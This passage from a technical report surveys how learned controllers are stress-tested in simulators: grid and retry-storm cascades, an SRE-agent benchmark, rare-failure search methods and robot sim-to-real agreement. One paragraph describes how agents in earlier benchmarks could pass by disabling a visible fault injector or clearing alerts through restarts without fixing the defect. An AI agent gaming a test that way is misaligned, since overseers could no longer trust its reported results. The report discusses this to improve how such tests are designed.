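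A power-flow program finds no solution in this case, and the simulation stops. The simulator thus registers that the grid failed but leaves out the period of falling voltage in which an operator might have saved it. The RL2Grid policies could not have used that warning anyway, because their standard observations leave out voltage. (Dogoulis and Cordy do give their policy voltage estimates.)

Overvoltage can also cause a cascade. If high voltage trips generators that were helping to hold the voltage down, the voltage rises further and trips more of them, as happened in Spain and Portugal in 2025. RL2Grid's rules for tripping lines and ending an episode cover overloads, unmet demand and separated sections of the grid, but set no upper limit on voltage.

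The simulator cannot reproduce fast oscillations because its power-flow equations describe a grid that has already settled. It calculates one steady state every five minutes, and an oscillation with a period of four seconds, similar to the one that preceded the August 1996 blackout in western North America, would complete 75 cycles between two steps. Shortening the steps would not help without equations for how generators speed up and slow down.

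Marchesini and colleagues name further gaps. Real transmission grids can have thousands of substations, and their operators must plan for the loss of any single component, whereas a random opponent may never remove the one whose loss does the most damage. Automatic disconnection after ten minutes is also unrealistic, since operators do everything they can to prevent lines from overheating. A good score in RL2Grid is therefore evidence that a policy can manage overloads in a simplified grid, but says almost nothing about blackouts that start with voltage problems or oscillations.

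### Cascades in computing services

Computing services can fail in a similar way without any equipment breaking. In a *metastable failure*, a brief fault overloads a service, and the overload continues after the fault has gone, for example because of automatic retries.

Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and its users make 700. If an app gets no answer within one second, it sends the request again, up to three times. The service still processes the abandoned attempts because nothing removes them from the queue.

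Now a fault reduces the server's capacity to 400 requests a second for ten seconds. If the apps did not retry, a backlog of 3,000 requests would build up. Once capacity returned, the server would have 300 requests a second to spare and would clear the backlog in ten seconds.

With retries, delays pass one second almost immediately. Every attempt then times out, so each request becomes four attempts and the load rises to 2,800 a second. When capacity returns to 1,000 a second, the backlog keeps growing by 1,800 a second. The server runs at full capacity, but every response arrives after the app's attempt has timed out.

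Let λ be the number of new requests per second, μ the capacity, and r the number of retries. The service can run normally if λ < μ, but it can also remain stuck if

λ(1 + r) > μ

In the example, both conditions hold when users make between 250 and 1,000 requests a second. Within that range, whether the service works depends on whether something recently disturbed it, as well as on current traffic. To end the failure, an operator has to cut new requests below 250 a second or turn off the retries.

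A simulator that replays recorded arrivals at a fixed rate cannot produce a metastable failure, because delays cause the extra requests that sustain it. The queue formula for shortages has the same limitation, since it assumes that arrivals don't depend on delay. The test also has to continue after the fault ends, because a slow recovery and a permanent overload look the same at first.

*Adversarial Network Imagination* (Sriram, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate chains of failures for simulated telecom networks, but its published comparisons are only qualitative.

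### Language-model agents as operators

Companies have begun to use language models to diagnose and repair faults in computing services. The model reads monitoring data and issues commands, so it acts as a learned policy in a closed loop. *SREGym* (Clark, Su et al., 2026) tests such agents on 90 problems, which run on real software in a test cluster with artificial traffic. It is not a digital twin, because it has no link to a service in use. But its timeouts, queues and retries come from actual programs, which removes one source of modelling error.

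One of the problems is a metastable failure. A hotel-booking application receives 3,000 requests a second, waits only 50 milliseconds for an answer, and retries up to 30 times. A short burst of processor stress makes requests time out. If every retry failed, the load would reach 93,000 attempts a second.

For each problem, the agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. Clark and colleagues count a run as a success only if both the diagnosis and the repair are right. They ran every problem three times without noise and three times with noise (brief, harmless disturbances unrelated to the fault). Thirteen problems involve types of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked, including hardware faults and metastable failures.

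| Agent and model | All 90, quiet | All 90, noise | 13 new types, quiet | 13 new types, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 53.7% | 28.2% | 48.7% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 39.6% | 17.9% | 10.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 45.9% | 15.4% | 17.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.4% | 26.7% | 10.3% | 12.8% |

The agents did much worse on the new types of failure than on the rest. The size of the drop is uncertain because each figure in the last two columns comes from only 39 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 runs without noise and 19 of 39 with it, although noise should make the task harder.

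The case studies are more informative about metastable failures. Each of these problems combines a visible trigger, such as the retry settings, with a hidden limit on the service's resources. The agents usually found the trigger, but none identified how it interacts with the resource limit. In one run, Codex found the limit and then dismissed the trigger as a side effect. In another problem, an agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two parts of the application and blamed an artificial network delay that did not exist.

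Agents sometimes repaired the service despite misdiagnosing the problem, by correcting the settings and restarting the affected programs. Across all 90 problems, they fixed 22% to 62% of the cases they had misdiagnosed, depending on the agent and the noise. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the agent found the cause. An agent that restarts a service but leaves the retry settings alone may get it running again, but the next brief fault could bring it down.

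These tests measure recovery more than prevention. The average time to repair a problem ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, counting attempts that timed out as 30 minutes. A retry storm like the one in the worked example develops within seconds, so an agent this slow can only repair the damage afterwards.

SREGym also explains how a fault-injection test can go wrong. In two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the programs that inject faults run where the agent can see them, so it can turn off the injector instead of repairing the service. In 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems, an agent could clear the alert by repeatedly restarting programs, without fixing the defect. Some other benchmarks inject only symptoms, such as dropped data packets, and leave the agent nothing to repair. SREGym hides its injectors, creates actual defects, and checks the state of the system rather than the alerts.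 Sonnet 4.6 graded every agent's diagnoses, including those from the two agents that use Sonnet 4.6, so this part of the grading is less independent. A human expert agreed with Sonnet's grades on 95% of a sample of 100.

Diagnosis has also been difficult for somewhat newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on ITBench diagnosis problems. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30%. Gemini took 83 turns on average and GPT-5.5 only 31, so taking more turns did not produce better answers. The scoring penalises a model for naming components other than the true cause, which matters in a cascade because many components fail but only one or two started it. These scores date from May 2026, and later models may well do better.

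### RAND's simulations with many operators

In each of the experiments above, one policy controls the system. Real grids have many operators, and policies that work well separately may interact badly. In a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as more operators adopt AI.

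Their model is a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. Each operator's payoff is its own profit or benefit minus a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and total demand. The payoff for a generator that produces power P is

payoff = −(αP² + βP) − λ × |supply − demand|

where α and β set its costs and λ the size of the penalty. Demand here includes the power lost in transmission. In each round one randomly chosen operator may change how much it produces or buys, unless a communication fault has cut it off. It picks an action a with probability

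exp(T × payoff of a) / sum of exp(T × payoff) over all available actions

where a higher T makes the best action more likely. Poor choices are unlikely but always possible.

Tapia and colleagues represent AI by changing one ability at a time, and nothing in their model learns. In the most important case, operators with AI can choose any level of production or purchase, while the others consider only levels close to their present one. The researchers simulated 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 adopters of each type, and also simulated cases where only generators or only buyers used AI. They ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 rounds each, and measured the combined welfare of all operators.

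With few adopters, welfare rose and stayed high. With more, welfare rose faster at first, but a growing number of runs then dropped to a much lower level and stayed there. The paper is inconsistent about where the change occurs. One sentence says the stable case has six adopters of each type, but the figure it refers to shows three.

None of the other three abilities that AI might provide (faster decisions, more reliable communication, and a higher chance of picking the best action) caused the drop.

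The size of possible mistakes explains most of this result. An operator with the full set of actions occasionally picks an extreme one, which creates a large mismatch between supply and demand. The next operator to act may be the wrong type to correct it, or may be unable to change its output enough. An operator restricted to small changes makes only small mistakes, which others can easily correct.

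A longer menu of actions also makes mistakes more frequent. Suppose an operator is 100,000 times less likely to choose any given bad action than the best one. The operator will then choose badly about 1% of the time if there are 1,000 bad actions, but only about 0.01% of the time if there are ten.

The model has no overloaded lines, failing substations or cascades, as Tapia and colleagues acknowledge, and the paper describes no confusion among operators without AI. RAND's summary for general readers, however, calls the model a working power grid and says that these operators struggled to make sense of the others' moves. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they based their work. In that model every operator chooses from the full menu, so widespread adoption of "AI" simply brings their version closer to the original. The low-welfare state may be a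 feature of this particular algorithm.

The simulations are therefore weak evidence that AI would make a real grid less stable. They better support limiting how far any one operator can move in a single step, whether or not it uses AI. However, when every operator in the model could make only small changes, welfare settled well below the level it reached when a few operators were unrestricted. To find out whether such limits prevent cascades, researchers would have to run several policies at once in a simulator where lines can trip.

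## Automated searches for rare failures

The experiments described so far mostly used scenarios that people wrote or that a simulator drew at random. Either approach can miss a combination of disturbances that causes the policy to fail once in a million days.

### How far random testing goes

Suppose a policy has the same small chance p of failing on each simulated day, and the days are independent. The chance of n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

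p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

According to the statistical rule of three, after n failure-free runs the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A bound of 1% therefore takes 300 failure-free runs, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. On one processor, three million runs take 17 days at half a second each, or more than 340 years at an hour each.

Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. An estimate within 30% of the true rate, at 90% confidence, requires about 30 failures, or 30 million runs if the rate is one in a million. The count starts again whenever engineers retrain the policy. Runs that share the same week of weather are not independent.

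Even a very long test bounds the failure rate only in the simulator and only under the disturbances the testers chose to sample. For example, if the twin's chillers never break, three billion runs will not test the policy against a chiller failure.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* treats the disturbances as moves in a game against the policy. A learning program chooses the disturbances and tries to find the likeliest sequence that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the program this reward:

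- at each step, the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability
- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus
- at the end of a run without one, a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, which measures how close the run came to failing

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failures score highest. Suppose a server room overheats if a chiller breaks, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance, or if there are three unusually hot hours in a row, each with a 1 in 10 chance. The logarithms add up to −9.2 for the broken chiller and −6.9 for the hot spell, so the hot spell scores higher. The miss distance could be the number of degrees by which the hottest rack stayed under its limit. Without it, all failure-free runs would look equally bad, and nothing would guide the program's next search.

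Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games. Each run has four steps.

1. Starting from a fixed state, the program picks disturbances that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a sequence it has not tried before, it adds that sequence to its tree.
3. It completes the run with random disturbances.
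4. It uses the total reward to update its estimates for every disturbance along the way.

They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the system as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see. The search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly, and it returned to an earlier state by replaying the same seeds. An engineer could search a twin assembled from several suppliers' programs the same way, provided that every random process in the twin takes a seed.

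A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In several three-aircraft encounters, all three aircraft received the same instruction, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem and was working on it.

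Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that ACAS X handled worse than TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. They ran both systems on the same seeds and rewarded the search when only one failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, from 10 of the situations. The reverse search found 39 that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 situations.

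### From a list of failures to a probability

The 18% figure is the share of starting situations, chosen to make a conflict likely, in which a program trying to cause a near-collision succeeded. It is not the chance that ACAS X fails, and more computing time would probably raise it. For the probability of a near-collision, Lee and colleagues cite separate random simulations. One of these used 75 million encounters and gave about 3.6 in 10,000 for ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 for TCAS.

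This kind of search produces a list of failures that engineers can fix even without knowing how often each would occur. An operator deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable needs a probability, and estimating it requires a credible distribution of disturbances.

*Importance sampling* estimates the probability with far fewer runs. The tester draws scenarios from a harsher distribution q instead of the realistic distribution p, and then corrects for the difference:

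failure probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ Fᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where n is the number of runs, xᵢ is the scenario in run i, and Fᵢ is 1 if that run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a chiller breaks on 1 day in 10,000, and the policy lets the room overheat on 20% of those days. The true failure rate is 1 in 50,000. The tester simulates 1,000 days and breaks the chiller on half of them. The room overheats on 100 days. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Random testing would need more than five million simulated days for the same precision.

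The estimate depends directly on the assumed breakdown rate. If chillers really break on 1 day in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The tester can correct this without new simulations by changing the weights, but must first learn the right rate.

A poor choice of q is harder to notice. It must give a nonzero probability to every scenario that could cause a failure. If power cuts also overheat the room and the tester never simulates one, the estimate omits those failures and nothing in the results shows that they are missing. Failures that are rarely sampled can also distort the estimate. In the example, a day with a working chiller has a weight of about 2. If the room overheated on just one such day, the estimate would jump to about 1 in 500, a hundredfold increase from a single run.

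### Accelerated road tests

The best-known use of importance sampling on a learned system is in testing automated vehicles. It would take hundreds of millions of miles or more of ordinary driving to show that an automated vehicle is as safe as a human driver. Feng, Sun and colleagues (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023) trained a neural network to select moments when one of the surrounding vehicles would attempt a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. It did this only occasionally, and the rest of the time those vehicles drove as recorded human drivers do.

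Most moments on a road are uneventful and the network learns nothing from them, so the researchers trained it only on moments when a crash was possible within about a second. In one demonstration, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and training succeeded where the standard method had made no progress.

On a simulated stretch of two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs with ordinary traffic and about 91,000 with the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The crash rate in the trained traffic was 3.2 in 1,000, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. After reweighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test, both overall and for each type of crash. At the measured rate, the 234 million ordinary-traffic runs used for this comparison would contain only about 37 crashes, so it was a much weaker check on the rarer crash types.

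The method can fail under a different training scheme. When the network learned from runs generated by its own current policy, crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. An operator relying on that estimate could have mistaken the vehicle for a safe one.

Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two test tracks and fed its software virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They estimated that reaching it in ordinary traffic would take more than 20 million tests on each track. That is too many to drive, so they could not check the track estimates as they had checked the simulated ones.

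Traffic trained against one vehicle may be inefficient for testing another, so *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the traffic to the vehicle under test. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) combines importance sampling with a search for failure regions to certify the failure probability from a given set of starting states.

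### Splitting

*Splitting* reaches a rare failure in stages. It needs a measure of how close a run is to failing, such as the temperature of the hottest rack.

1. The tester sets a series of rising temperatures that ends at the failure limit.
2. The tester simulates 1,000 days and saves the state of each one that reaches the lowest temperature in the series.
3. From those saved states, the tester starts 1,000 new runs with fresh random disturbances, and saves the ones that reach the next temperature.
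4. This continues up to the limit, and the product of the shares that succeeded at each stage is the failure probability.

If a tenth of the runs succeed at each of six stages, the estimated failure probability is one in a million, from 6,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and random testing would need more than 18 million runs to match that precision. The real error is larger because many runs descend from the same few ancestors. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, a version of this method, and warns that too few samples at each stage can make the estimate substantially wrong.

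Splitting works better for gradual changes, such as a room heating up, than for failures that happen in one jump. In the earlier example of three power lines, each line carried 80% of its rating until a tree fell, so line loading would have provided no intermediate stages for splitting to use.

### Random Chemistry

For power grids, the search can instead look for small sets of outages that start a blackout. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, used a model of the Polish grid at its 2004 winter peak, with 2,896 lines and transformers. They adjusted the model so that it could survive the loss of any single line or transformer. There are about 4.2 million possible pairs of outages and 4 billion triples. Simulating one cascade took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, so checking every pair on one machine would take a few weeks, and every triple would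 take decades.

Random Chemistry starts with far too many outages and removes them.

1. Disconnect 80 randomly chosen lines or transformers. This nearly always causes a large blackout, which Rezaei and colleagues define as the loss of at least 5% of demand.
2. Try random subsets of 40 until one still causes a large blackout.
3. Repeat with subsets of 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5, starting again from step 1 if 20 tries at any size all fail.
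4. Test the combinations within the last five, beginning with pairs, until a minimal set appears. A set is minimal if restoring any one of its members would prevent the large blackout.

Each success took about 47 simulations on average. The search found 38,212 dangerous triples and all 540 dangerous pairs. Rezaei and colleagues confirmed the total of 540 by checking every pair.

The search can also estimate how many sets it has missed. As it continues, it finds the same sets again more and more often, and the rate of repeats indicates the total, about 64,000 for triples. The risk from sets of a given size is then

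risk ≈ (estimated total ÷ number found) × Σ (blackout size × product of the outage probabilities)

where the sum runs over the sets found. Adding the results for pairs and triples gave an average of 50.5 kW of demand lost to large blackouts. After one million simulations, the 95% interval was 50.1 to 50.4 kW with Random Chemistry and 44.5 to 62.8 kW with random sampling. Overall, Random Chemistry was at least 100 times faster. Its interval was slightly too narrow, since the estimate after 20 million simulations was just above it, but the difference is trivial.

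The method gives both a list and a risk estimate, which are more useful together. Halving the outage probabilities of just three lines cut the estimated risk by 33%. Rezaei and colleagues also found that, on a smaller test grid, the risk of very large blackouts peaked at about 70% of the reference demand, so a stress test that covered only peak demand would have missed the highest risk. The cheapest way to meet moderate demand used distant generators, which loaded the critical lines more heavily.

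Rezaei and colleagues had no failure rates for the Polish grid's lines, so they assigned rates at random to match the average and spread on the smaller grid. The 50.5 kW figure therefore does not describe the real Polish grid. They also assumed that outages are independent. If each line had one hour-long outage a year, a particular pair would be out together about 1 hour in 77 million. If a storm that takes out one line has a 10% chance of taking out its neighbour, a joint outage of that pair becomes nearly 900 times more likely. The list of dangerous sets would stay the same, but the risk estimate could change greatly.

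No learned policy controlled this grid. To test one, an engineer would let it respond during each simulated cascade, and the search would return the sets of outages that the policy failed to handle.

### Searches against learned controllers

Recent studies have searched for failures of learned controllers in computer networks. The difficulty is keeping the disturbances plausible, because almost any controller fails if conditions are unrealistic enough.

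*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) tested two controllers that route data through a model of Google's B4 network. LMTE uses a language model, and Teal is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Both were more than 99.5% accurate on ordinary test data. A search program edited the demands for traffic between sites, and its reward was how much less traffic the controller's routing carried than the best possible routing would have.

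To keep the demands plausible, the program replaced each edited set with the nearest set within limits the operator chose. No single demand could exceed the largest in the training data, and neither could the total. The table gives the worst shortfall found, as a share of the network's total link capacity.

| Controller | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| LMTE | 57.5% | 15.4% |
| Teal | 64.7% | 9.4% |

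The limits reversed the ranking of the two controllers. They also define plausibility loosely, because a set of demands can stay within every limit and still be a combination that never occurs. Each test involved a single routing decision, so it could not reveal errors that build up in a closed loop.

*CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested congestion controllers in a closed loop, sending real packets over an emulated link. These controllers set how fast a computer sends data. A learned adversary varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 megabits per second. With no other restriction, it swung the bandwidth from one extreme to the other, which would hurt any controller. The researchers therefore limited the average change per step to 48 megabits per second, which still allows very rough conditions. The table shows the share of available bandwidth that each controller used.

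| Controller | Learned? | Random variation | Worst variation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Yes | 95.6% | 83.5% |
| Canopy | Yes | 89.7% | 82.7% |
| Cubic | No | 94.5% | 75.7% |
| Vegas | No | 65.2% | 48.4% |
| Illinois | No | 98.7% | 80.3% |
| LP | No | 85.6% | 56.0% |

The two learned controllers lost less than the four hand-written ones, but these may not be the worst cases. For four of the six controllers, the most harmful variation came from an adversary trained against a different controller. For example, the adversary trained against Cubic reduced Cubic's use of bandwidth only to 86.8%, while the one trained against Vegas reduced it to 75.7%. A small loss may therefore mean only that the search was poor.

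Training Orca on the adversary's bandwidth patterns raised its use of bandwidth under attack from 85.5% to 91.7% and changed its performance in ordinary conditions by less than 1%.

Similar searches exist for power grids. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), an agent learned how to disturb a controller's inputs, unlike Grid2Op's random opponent. On a 14-substation grid, it seriously reduced the performance of an AI controller that withstood most random disturbances.

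### Scenarios from language models

A language model can propose chains of failures that no engineer has listed, but some of them will be impossible. Sriram and colleagues check the plausibility of each chain in two stages. The model first receives a graph showing which parts of a telecom network depend on which, and each event it proposes must follow from earlier events along those dependencies. A program then converts the chain into timed commands, such as cutting the fibre between two sites at a given second, and a simulator runs them. The researchers call this simulator a digital twin, but they built it from public network maps and traffic records.

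The graph excludes impossible chains but assigns no probabilities, so the output is a list of chains that are not ranked by likelihood. The graph may also exclude real failures, since a chain through a dependency missing from the graph would look impossible. Sriram and colleagues did not test a learned controller.

### When the search finds a flaw in the simulator

A search rewarded for finding failures will find errors in the simulator as readily as weaknesses in the policy. Suppose a policy fails once in a million runs, and a bug in the simulator causes a false failure once in 100,000. About ten of every eleven failures will then be false, and the search may concentrate on the bug because those failures are easier to find.

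In a mild example from the ACAS X study, some near-collisions involved one aircraft suddenly climbing or diving towards another. Lee and colleagues judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, partly because the simulator left out the effect of the real system's advance warnings to pilots about nearby traffic. In a grid simulator, a power-flow calculation may stop without a solution because of a numerical problem, and a carelessly designed test would count this as a blackout. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) calls for numerical checks on power-flow results.

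The usual reply to this objection is to replay each failure in a more detailed simulator or on real equipment, which is practical because the list is short. A simulator that takes an hour per run is far too slow for three million random runs, but it could replay the 43 near-collisions from the first two ACAS X searches in under two days. The tester should replay the disturbances and let the policy choose its actions again, since the detailed simulator will give it slightly different observations. Small changes to the timing and size of the disturbances are also worth trying, because a failure that disappears when a fault occurs one second later may be a numerical artifact.

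When the system under test is software, the search can run on the real program from the start. *AdvNet* (2026) generated hostile network conditions for 27 congestion controllers implemented in operating-system kernels and exposed previously unnoticed bugs in Linux. The bugs were in deployed code, so the objection about simulator flaws does not apply.

Replaying failures removes false alarms but cannot reveal failures that the first simulator could not produce. The simulator in the Random Chemistry study omits voltage collapse, for example, so no blackout on its list begins with one. Discarding false failures without adding missed ones can only lower the estimated failure probability. Replaying a random sample of the runs that passed gives some protection. If 300 such replays produce no failure, then by the rule of three the first simulator missed failures in at most about 1% of its passes.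 That bound is still 10,000 times the target of one in a million.

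## Robot trials that run the same policies in simulation and in reality

The most direct way to find out whether a simulator predicts a policy's performance is to run the policy in both the simulator and the real system, from matching starting states, and compare the results. Much of this evidence comes from robot arms. A trial usually takes a minute or less, and a failure rarely does more harm than dropping a block, which researchers can put back before trying the next policy. They can therefore let many policies fail many times on the real robot as well as in simulation, whereas no grid operator could allow repeated failures on a real grid.

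Real trials are scarce. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a study of surgical robots, explains that someone has to reset the scene by hand after each run and that there are too few robots to run trials in parallel. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies report success rates from only about 20 to 40 real trials.

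### Three measures of agreement

Suppose four policies have the following success rates.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rank | Simulated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 20% | 10% | 4 | 4 |

*Pearson correlation*, r, measures how close the points come to a rising straight line when an engineer plots simulated success against real success:

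r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are policy i's real and simulated success rates, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, here 52.5 and 40. This gives 1,500 ÷ √(1,875 × 1,400) = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

*Spearman rank correlation* applies the same formula to the ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n³ − n)

where n is the number of policies and dᵢ the difference between policy i's two ranks. B and C are each one place out, so the result is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

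*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, also measures how much real success would be lost by relying on a wrong order. For each policy, the engineer finds every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest gap in real success among them. MMRV is the average of these gaps over all the policies. B and C are 10 points apart in reality, so the four values are 0, 0.10, 0.10 and 0, and MMRV is 0.05. If the simulator had swapped A and B instead, the rank correlation would still be 0.8, but MMRV would be 0.10, because A's real success rate is 20 points higher than B's.

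A constant error does not affect any of the three measures. The simulated rates in the table are 12.5 points too low on average, and subtracting another 10 points from each would leave all three measures unchanged. An engineer who needs to know whether a policy meets a limit therefore also needs the average error. MMRV is also small whenever the policies perform about equally well in reality, even if the simulator ranks them at random.

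### Five policies in three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, with a real robot arm. None of the simulators has a live data link to the arm. The researchers tested five policies, all vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. They matched nine tabletop tasks across the simulators and the real arm, including picking up, rotating, opening and closing objects. They perturbed each task in four ways: changing the lighting or image quality, moving the objects, rewording the instruction, and substituting objects the policy had not seen. They ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones, with 20 simulated and 5 real trials for each combination of policy, task and perturbation.

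The table gives the rank correlation between simulated and real results.

| Simulator | Lighting and image | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Average MMRV put the simulators in the same order, at 0.128 for SIMPLER, 0.060 for VLA-Arena and 0.030 for REALM.

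With only five policies, a rank correlation of 0.7 could be due to chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with the real one, so a random order would do this well about 12% of the time. An average of 0.70 over four perturbations would be much less likely by chance if the four results were independent. But REALM ranked the policies in the same order under three of the perturbations and swapped only two adjacent policies under the fourth, so the average is closer to the evidence from one test than from four.

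The real ranking is uncertain too. Each policy had about 45 real trials per perturbation, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and the difference between two policies has one of about 10. REALM's average MMRV corresponds to only 3 points, so some of REALM's apparent ranking mistakes may be errors in the real ranking.

The choice of simulator also matters less if the engineer only wants to find the best policy. π0.5 ranked first under all four perturbations in both REALM and VLA-Arena, and under three of the four in reality.

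The researchers replaced the banana in a REALM task with five other items, including a carrot and a hot dog, to check whether mismatched objects explained the disagreements. Success rates changed, but the policies' ranking stayed the same. They conclude that the simulator's overall realism matters more than the exact objects, though they tried this on only one task.

### Fine-tuning to the simulator

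A policy trained on real camera images may do badly in a simulator simply because the simulated images look unfamiliar. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policies on a few demonstrations of each task collected in REALM. The average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and MMRV halved to 0.015.

Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement. With 20, the policy rankings were still reasonable, but the simulator predicted the effects of the perturbations less well than before any fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the policies had overfitted to simple simulated scenes and become less sensitive to changes such as rewording. They could identify the best number only by comparing against real results, so an engineer without such results would not know how many demonstrations to use.

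Fine-tuning also changes the network. If an engineer fine-tunes a policy on a twin, stress-tests the fine-tuned version and then deploys the original, the engineer has tested a different policy from the one deployed.

Some simulators depend more than others on fine-tuning policies on simulated data. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes from videos of real workspaces and ran policies in them without fine-tuning to the simulator. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, r averaged 0.91 and MMRV 0.018. The same policies had an average r more than 0.59 lower in PolaRiS, an earlier system that improves its agreement by fine-tuning policies on simulated data. Scoring each step of a task separately raised SimFoundry's average r from 0.90 to 0.95. A long task can fail at one difficult step, and a single pass-or-fail score hides how well the simulator predicts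 the other steps.

### Do policies fail under the same conditions?

The finding closest to stress testing concerns which perturbations do the most damage. For each policy and perturbation, the researchers behind the three-simulator comparison calculate

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this perturbation) ÷ (best success rate − worst success rate)

where the best and worst rates are the policy's own highest and lowest across the perturbations. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time under changed lighting, 70% with reworded instructions, 50% with moved objects and 40% with new objects. Its sensitivities are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The table gives averages over the five policies.

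| | Lighting and image | Wording | Layout | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

REALM ranked the perturbations in the right order of severity, although it exaggerated the effect of rewording instructions. In VLA-Arena, moving the objects hurt performance far more than introducing new ones, but the reverse was true on the real arm. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly under reworded instructions, but an engineer who relied on it would have worked on the wrong weakness first. SIMPLER had no test with new objects, the most damaging perturbation.

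The simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced these patterns better. With only three simulators, that could easily be a coincidence.

The design of each perturbation also affects the result. REALM's original layout test moved only the clutter and left the object to be grasped in place, so a policy could pass by repeating a memorised movement. The researchers changed the test to move the object. For new objects, they used each simulator's own default set, so the results in that column are not fully comparable across simulators.

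Sensitivity also doesn't show the absolute size of a drop in performance. A policy that drops from 80% to 78% under its worst perturbation and one that drops from 80% to 20% both have a sensitivity of 1. A simulator could therefore understate the effect of every perturbation by the same factor and still match the real pattern exactly. A stress tester should also report each drop from undisturbed conditions in percentage points.

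### The right order but the wrong success rate

Sato, Matsushima and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, reconstruct one workspace from a short video. The reconstruction supplies the policy's input images, while the physics simulation covers only the robot, the movable objects and the surface they rest on. They call the result a digital twin, but it has no live data link.

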